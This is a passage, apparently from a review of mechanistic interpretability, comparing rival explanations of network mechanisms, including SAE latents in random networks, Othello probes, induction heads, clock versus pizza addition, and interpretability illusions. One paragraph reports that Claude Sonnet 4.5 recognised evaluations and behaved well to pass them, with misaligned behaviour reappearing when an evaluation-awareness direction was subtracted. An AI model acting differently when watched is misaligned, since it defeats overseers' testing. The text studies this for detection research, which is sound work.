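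In many settings, latents from the random versions scored about as well as latents from the trained models, while the control scored at about chance. The 16 latents that Heap and colleagues show in detail from the largest trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and those from the control scored about 0.5. The pattern also held when they trained SAEs on ten times as much text. They also tested SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents. These reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but their descriptions scored about as well.

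The sampled latents suggest an explanation. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to running shoes or medical training devices. In a randomised version, another fires on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson". A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent that detects the word, and that latent's activity is easy to predict.

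A short calculation shows how this structure can survive random weights. If the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a combination of the same features along different directions. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure in this way, and some that they make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

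They also found a difference between trained and randomised models that did not show in the average scores. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but in randomised models it did not. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, whereas in the randomised models a wider spread generally went with a worse description.

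Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that the latents reflect complex, learned computations. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from a trained model, and they note that they studied only one family of models, with one dataset and one model to describe the latents.

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on one layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Latents from the trained model scored only slightly higher on descriptions than those from the random model, but did much better on most tests with labelled data, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography. Part of this advantage comes from the model itself, since classifiers built directly on its activations were right 94% of the time, against 84% for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Heap and colleagues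 partly because they used detection instead of fuzzing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also got similar scores for trained and random models with detection.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average for random networks. The discussion also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023. An SAE trained on a small model with random weights had many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for the other latents.

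Heap and colleagues agree with the critics on most of this. If random networks produce high scores about as often as trained ones, a high average score is little evidence that training produced the concepts. An accurate description of a latent that responds to many different words is better evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related control that randomises parts of the SAE instead of the network.

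### One neuron, several names

A neuron's description can also depend on which texts researchers use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to detect historical events or sentences that begin with a date. On novels, its top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

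Many other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activations, and there is no reason to think BERT uses those directions as units.

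Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different dataset produces a different cluster at the far end. Testing a description on new passages does not solve this problem if the passages come from the same dataset. For example, "Questions about songs" might predict neuron 221 quite well on new Quora questions.

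Some directions did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, this happened for 27% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. Only 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets, but that is about twice as many as expected by chance.

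They recommend testing every description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using varied text, with each set of top passages drawn from at least two sources. This makes the illusion less likely but does not rule it out, since a neuron may still activate most strongly on only one kind of text.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

A familiar concept can also give researchers the wrong idea of how a network stores information. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs and capture their opponent's discs by turning them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations,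 to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. Only non-linear probes did this well, so they concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In the network's last layer, the probes had these accuracies:

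| What the probe reports | Type of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 74.4% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.3% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.5% |

The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the legality of a move depends only on whose discs are where. Colour is harder to read from the network because a disc that is "mine" is black on one player's turn and white on the other's. Its colour is therefore an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute if the network stores these two facts separately.

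Interventions alone barely separated the two accounts. Researchers edited the activations to change a disc's owner, then checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the new board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without any edit, 0.12 after editing through the non-linear colour probe, and 0.10 after simply adding a "mine" or "yours" direction. The linear account is simpler, and Nanda and colleagues also found independent support for it. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

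Both defenders and critics of the preference for familiar concepts can cite this case. Any Othello player would recognise "mine" and "yours", and the network learned the distinction from lists of moves alone. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found that seven language models trained on the game also learned the board layout. But researchers first used the most obvious human description of the board, which led them to a more complicated account of the network. The board is also only part of the mechanism. From about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves before its representation of the board was complete, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler circuits for such positions.

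### Defining a concept without naming it

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, such as all the pictures of tigers in a dataset. The set of inputs that activates a neuron is therefore a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. In their illustration, neurons 1, 2 and 4 fire on every tiger, but neuron 4 also fires on every car. The accurate name for neuron 4 is "tigers and cars", but nobody would normally group them, so whether a neuron has one meaning or several depends partly on our vocabulary.

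This definition lets researchers measure how well a group of neurons matches a concept. The group *detects* tigers if all its neurons fire on every tiger. It *separates* tigers if, in addition, at least one neuron stays inactive for each non-tiger input in the dataset. To *approximate* the concept, the group must also match it closely across the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the dataset has no examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ordinary ReLU SAE cannot capture some concepts, however many neurons it has. Each neuron has a flat boundary, so a group can only mark out a region without dents or holes. If one concept surrounds another, no such region can contain the outer one and exclude the inner one.

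Researchers can also look for concepts without using labels or starting from a human concept. They take any set of inputs, find all the neurons that fire on every input in it, and then find all the inputs that activate all of those neurons. If this returns the original set, the SAE can pick out that set exactly. Zhang and colleagues arrange these sets in a lattice, a diagram of which sets contain which others. The lattice shows only when neurons fire, so researchers would still need interventions to find out what the network uses. They would also need random controls to find out what training added, because an SAE trained on a random network would have a lattice too.

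Joshi and colleagues say researchers have recovered a set of concepts if every explanation that fits the evidence agrees on them, apart from trivial differences such as their order or scale. They describe a type of SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers whatever varies between the texts, and people can name the results afterwards. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them, even though people have a word for each.

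## The case for expecting circuits already found elsewhere

The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, a circuit found in one network is a well-founded first guess about how another network does a similar task. In the same way, a zoologist dissecting an unfamiliar mammal expects to find a liver because every mammal dissected so far has had one.

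Researchers could in principle estimate the strength of this preference by counting, which is an advantage over the other three. Suppose they have fully analysed 20 networks trained on one task, and found mechanism M₁ in 18 and M₂ in the other two. Prior odds of nine to one in favour of M₁ are then reasonable for the next network, whichever mechanism is simpler or more familiar. It is also plausible that networks converge on the same mechanisms, because they often share an architecture, a training method and much of their data. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence from image models, many of which have curve detectors in their early layers, computed by analogous circuits.

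Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The team trained small networks on a family of related mathematical tasks and found that the networks consistently used one general algorithm, but that the number and choice of components changed with the random seed. They took this as compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. If only the weak version holds, researchers can use earlier findings to predict which family of circuits a network will use, but not which member of that family.

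### Induction heads

The standard example of a recurring circuit is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a model is given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An attention head in an early layer adds information to each word about the word before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head, which is in a later layer, attends to "sat" because of that mark and makes "sat" a more likely continuation. This works even for random sequences of tokens, so the model cannot simply have memorised common phrases.

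Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and abruptly, when most of the in-context learning also appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

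Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large models. They extended the conclusion to these models by appealing to a form of universality. They argued that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so "the simplest explanation is that mechanisms are the same". They presented this as a circumstantial case and warned that other explanations were possible.

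One such explanation involves function-vector heads. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites, these heads produce a vector that represents the task "give the opposite". Adding that vector to a prompt without useful examples can make the model do the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they took the top 2% of heads by each measure, the two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

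The two measures were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Ablating induction heads could therefore do damage by also removing some function-vector heads. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks demonstrated with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. When they removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy fell substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

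Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the definition of in-context learning. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models too, although the difference shrank with model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more in all three models tested, while in two of them induction heads became more important for predicting tokens late in a long text. The task also matters. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences, and removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance.

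Researchers who assumed universality were therefore right that large models have induction heads, but were misled about what the heads do there. How the heads develop during training may explain why the timing looked so persuasive. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no cases of the reverse. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, which then takes over. If so, induction heads could cause the early improvement in in-context learning without being its main cause in the finished model.

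### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Eight hours after six o'clock it is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Small networks trained on this task often place the numbers around a circle, with number a at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency, a whole number that sets the angle between consecutive numbers. For p = 12 and k = 1, that angle is 30°.

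An earlier study led by Neel Nanda found that a small transformer adds by adding angles, a method now called the clock. In the example, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The network has only coordinates to work with, so it has to multiply them:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The sine has a similar formula. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c). The score is 1 for the right answer, which is 2, and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

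Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, discovered that some networks average the two points instead. The points for 8 and 6 are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), and their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the slices around these lines give the pizza its name. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, and its midpoint is at 30°, on the other half of the same line. To double the angle, a network can use the approximation

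|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which needs absolute values but no multiplication. Absolute values are easy to compute with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

The pizza gives answer c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 1 and 7, because they are on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is the centre. Every answer then gets the same score. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

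Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had to give every token equal weight. Both reached perfect accuracy. The answers therefore could not distinguish the clock from the pizza, but the networks' scores could. When the researchers kept only one circle in the equal-weight network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. As the clock predicts, the ordinary network's score for the right answer did not depend on the distance between a and b. A team that studied only the equal-weight network's answers and preferred the mechanism already in the literature would have wrongly chosen the clock.

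The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues included only those that arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left a detailed analysis of these for later.

### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits one modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 6 modulo 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is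 2.

Numbers that leave the same remainder after division form a coset. For example, 2, 5, 8 and 11 all leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and a neuron whose activity rises and falls with a period of 3 responds equally to all four. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets of this kind, because no smaller number except 1 divides it. But a neuron that follows a wave still responds most strongly to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that gets strong support at every frequency.

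They prove that relatively few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their scores. For modulus n, the right answer beats every other answer by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with a probability of at least one half, if

m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59, six for n = 590 and eight for n = 5,900, so the number needed grows with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve, both in architectures associated with the clock and in those associated with the pizza.

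Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception, because they learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes sufficiently wide networks that learn every frequency and combine them by a kind of majority vote.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. This comparison moves the tie to a more abstract level without resolving it. Clocks and pizzas may both use several frequencies to narrow down the answer, but clocks multiply coordinates while pizzas take absolute values. That difference affects the networks' behavior. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between a and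 b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on that distance.

The unifying description is also quite easy to satisfy. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. But in many networks only one frequency fitted the theorem, and neurons at that frequency behaved like neurons at the others. The researchers therefore loosened the definition to count any run of neighbouring numbers on a neuron's circle as an approximate coset, so any neuron that follows a single wave will be active on one. Much of their evidence shows that neurons do follow waves, which was already part of the clock and pizza accounts. The logarithmic growth is more informative, as is their finding that networks trained with modulus 66, which has factors, tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

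Most of the same team later argued that the lower-level tie is not real either. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted the inputs to the hidden neurons that share a frequency. Both networks produced the filled disc expected of a pizza rather than the ring expected of a clock, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

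Their appendix supports a weaker conclusion. Zhong and colleagues had measured whether a network's scores respond the same way to small changes in a and in b, as they should in a pizza but not in a clock. That measure still showed a large difference between the two architectures, although it could not classify every network. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends on a + b, which averaging alone does not produce. Networks with ordinary attention may therefore be mostly pizza with some clock mixed in, a possibility Zhong and colleagues had already raised.

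### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied the clock to three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which they tested on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models store a number as a position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a position on a line that tracks its size, a shape they call a helix. Replacing a model's activations for a number with the corresponding point on a fitted helix had about 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations, comparing each at its best layer. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not work.

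In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, attention heads bring the two numbers, a and b, to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they took the idea of the clock from the modular-addition work. They regard the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the clock, but they could not isolate the step that produces this helix from the helices for a and b. They suppose the model uses the trigonometric formula for adding angles.

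The evidence that the models store numbers on helices is therefore much better than the evidence that they use the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. A model that can add has to represent the sum somehow, and if it stores numbers on helices, the sum will probably be on one too. The pizza algorithm or a large set of special rules could also put it there. The experiments support the helix directly, but the claim that the models add angles is largely carried over from the small networks.

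*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single procedure. On this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or one with certain digits, and promote the answers that fit. For example, the paper links one neuron to results between 4 and 6, and the tokens this neuron promotes most include "5", "05" and "005". In 2025, Anthropic traced addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described two parallel pathways, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes its last digit.

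These accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 responds to 5, 15, 25 and so on, so its activity repeats with a period of 10. We can describe this as a rule about the last digit or as a position on a circle. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier work that found a similar split, with slow waves used for the approximate size of the answer and fast waves for modular arithmetic. The descriptions probably differ partly because the researchers used different tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves and found circles, whereas Anthropic used a relative of the SAE, which tends to produce separate features for separate cases.

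The two accounts differ on how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. If it adds angles, one operation should handle every pair of numbers, whereas if it has a collection of rules, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm the sums that rule covers. Existing results do not settle this. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real inputs. The waves evidently capture a lot, but rules they do not describe could account for the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clock might be one of several methods a model uses at once.

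Questions about months test the analogy with small networks more directly, because they are modular addition problems. To find the month six months after August, a model could put the months on a circle of 12 and go straight from 8 and 6 to 2. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B instead uses its ordinary base-10 addition to get 14, then converts 14 to the second month, February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for days of the week and hours of the day.

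This mechanism uses several circles at once, as the small networks do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains why one is not enough. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, and the model needs the circle with period 20 to tell them apart. Researchers who expected the circuit from the small networks would have been right about the circles but wrong about their periods and the number of steps.

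### Finding what one is looking for

Once a circuit is well known, researchers can test a new network for its signature instead of working out the mechanism from scratch. This is quick, but other mechanisms may leave the same signature. For number circuits, the usual signature is spikes in the Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly a representation repeats at each period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. The same spikes appeared in the spectrum of a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

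Fu and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on identical text and tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from its representation. The classifier reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 on a transformer but did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10. They proved that such a signal is necessary for this kind of classification but not sufficient, because larger variation between numbers with the same last digit can hide the pattern. They criticise earlier studies, including the original work on the clock, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies less to Kantamneni and Tegmark, who also intervened on the helix.

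*Assign and Add* (2026) treats a match with a known signature as confirmation of a mechanism that the match cannot identify. The study tested whether a small transformer that learned to add the values of variables had converged on the known circuit, by checking whether the input to each neuron was a wave in one number plus a wave in the other. The match was nearly perfect, and the study calls this "confirming" that the model relies on the established mechanism. But a sum of two separate waves describes the numbers before the neuron has combined them, so it cannot show how the network adds. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues even use the same form to argue that networks do not use the clock. *Assign and Add* has other evidence that this layer performs the addition, but that evidence does not identify the method either.

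Such tests can distort the prior. Suppose the known circuit is present in half of all networks, and the test detects it in 95% of those but also gives a positive result in 80% of the others. Researchers will then report the circuit in 87.5% of networks. A team that takes its prior from the published count will start with odds of seven to one in favour of the circuit, when the true odds are even. Each new positive result will seem to support universality, although the test hardly distinguishes the circuit from its rivals.

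A test is much more informative if the rival mechanism would fail it. For example, Zhong and colleagues fitted both formulas to the same scores, and Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind of head while keeping the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses randomly chosen frequencies as a control when testing whether networks depend on the expected ones. It also helps to know whether training could have produced anything else. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proves that a single neuron trained on modular addition need not settle on one frequency, so the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that researchers will find neurons that do. Such tests matter more when researchers carry a circuit over to a new task. Chughtai and colleagues did this when they extended the clock to permutations, and later work disputes their account.

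*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses a known circuit as a source of hypotheses, then tests them with separate experiments. In its prompts, every sum is one too high, so the model has to learn to add one to the normal answer. The connections between the attention heads resembled an induction circuit, which suggested that some heads were copying the operation "add one" in the way that induction heads copy a word. The researchers removed these heads to see whether the model still added one. They also inserted the heads' output into plain prompts and measured how each digit's score changed. Each head contributed a different part of "add one", and none was among the function-vector heads identified in earlier work.

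## The case for leaving the tie unbroken

A team with two equally supported mechanisms doesn't have to pick one. Some researchers argue that the choice rarely matters, others that both accounts can be worth keeping, and others that an honest report should include every mechanism that fits the evidence.

### When prediction and control are enough

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team now starts from a practical goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and measures progress on a "proxy task", a related problem already present in today's models. This implies that a tie is harmless if both mechanisms lead to equal success on the task, though the post doesn't discuss ties.

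The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. The researchers understood little about how the model recognises tests, but they didn't need to for this purpose. Google DeepMind would similarly judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks rather than by how closely an explanation approximates the network.

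Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues, who deny that a network has one correct decomposition, would keep different explanations for different purposes. Someone who wants to control outputs may need to divide up the network differently from someone who wants to detect deception. This is a good reason to keep accounts at different levels, but not to keep rival accounts at the same level. The clock and pizza accounts differ on whether a network multiplies coordinates, and no research purpose can make both true of the same step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are pluralists only about the standards for judging explanations, which still allows for one correct mechanism.

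### Reporting everything the evidence allows

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state how much their evidence settles. They say a paper should specify its estimand (the exact quantity it aims to measure), the interventions needed to measure it, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses those interventions cannot tell apart).

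If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing the refusal, because something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusal on the tested prompts. But other mechanisms might also produce refusals, and the effect might not hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards). To say that a particular change would have stopped a particular jailbreak, we also need a model of what stays fixed when we make the change.

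The number of equally supported mechanisms depends on the available tests. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They don't take this result as evidence that the findings are unreliable, because they had to infer the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely.

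*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audits ten papers and similarly demands that researchers list the assumptions behind a causal claim and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) extends the idea to all scientific uses of machine learning. If researchers cannot say what else fits their data, it recommends presenting a mechanism as a coherent hypothesis, not a discovery.

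### A pathway the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that copies its input. Given x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The value of h₁ varies with the input, but no later part of the network uses it. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ carries x through the network. If we run the network on 1 and replace h₃ with its value from a run on 5, the output changes to 5, as expected.

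We can get the same output without changing h₃ by intervening on the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The value along this direction differs between the two runs because h₁ differs, and changing it affects the output through h₂. The intervention therefore uses a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

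Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, the model has to keep track of which name came first. They trained one direction to carry this information in the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They then copied values between prompts with the names in opposite orders:

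| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the neurons has a large effect, but copying all the neurons together slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction is an "interpretability illusion" and that these neurons play no meaningful part in the task. They acknowledge that the neurons might instead contain two directions that carry the order of the names but cancel each other out. The copying network shows how this could work. Changing the input from 1 to 5 along (1, 1, 0) adds 4 to the output, and along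 (1, −1, 0) it subtracts 4, so copying h₁ and h₂ together has no effect.

The researchers reject the rival mechanism partly because similar directions appeared even when they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the layer has learned. Their other reasons are priors. They think that strong features rarely cancel almost exactly, and that circuits are usually sparse, so it would be surprising if every layer between two communicating heads took part. They also assume that attention heads and neuron layers are the right units, because mixing them would probably make explanations less parsimonious.

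Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as facts about how networks distribute information, and point out that we can describe the copying network equally well as computing x or x − x + x. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, since an intervention that changes only 4% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts usually contribute to one answer, so a shift of nearly half is large for a single part. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

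The reply's technical objection is to the test in the middle row of the table, which removes the part of a direction that nothing reads and checks whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues calculate that h₃, the correct answer in the copying network, keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion too. But they don't rescale what remains to unit length, which an intervention on a direction requires. With rescaling, h₃ keeps its whole effect. So does (1, 1, 0), because in a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output becomes the same one after the unread part is removed and the rest is rescaled. The copying network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the neurons in a layer jointly write 768 numbers.

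Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure part of what is in dispute by comparing the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the whole internal state at the same place. Copying involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

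In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a direction trained on film reviews had about three times the effect of copying the whole state just before the output. In another set of sentences, copying the whole state at one word had no measurable effect, but a trained direction there moved the answer about half as far as replacing the entire input did. Most effects of this second kind were much smaller. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead set a target based on what the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

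Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison would flag the GPT-2 neurons, where the trained direction has a far larger effect than the whole layer. It would also flag the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and miss (1, 1, 0) in the copying network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state. Measuring the excess separates what a direction can make the network do from what the network does by itself, but Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that it doesn't settle whether an effect is an illusion.

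### Control or a true account

Which mechanism matters depends on the researcher's aim. Makelov and colleagues also studied fact editing, in which researchers change the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different location for the Eiffel Tower. Such an edit can work through a dormant pathway, and they don't consider this a fault, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Dormant pathways may explain an earlier finding that edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

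An engineer who only wants to change a model's answer doesn't need to know whether the fact is stored at the edited location or can merely be edited there, but someone who wants to know where the model keeps its facts has to break that tie. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the group of directions that related concepts share, while editing knowledge needs each concept separately. A tie within the group would then be harmless for steering but not for editing.

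### "Underdetermined" as a formal verdict

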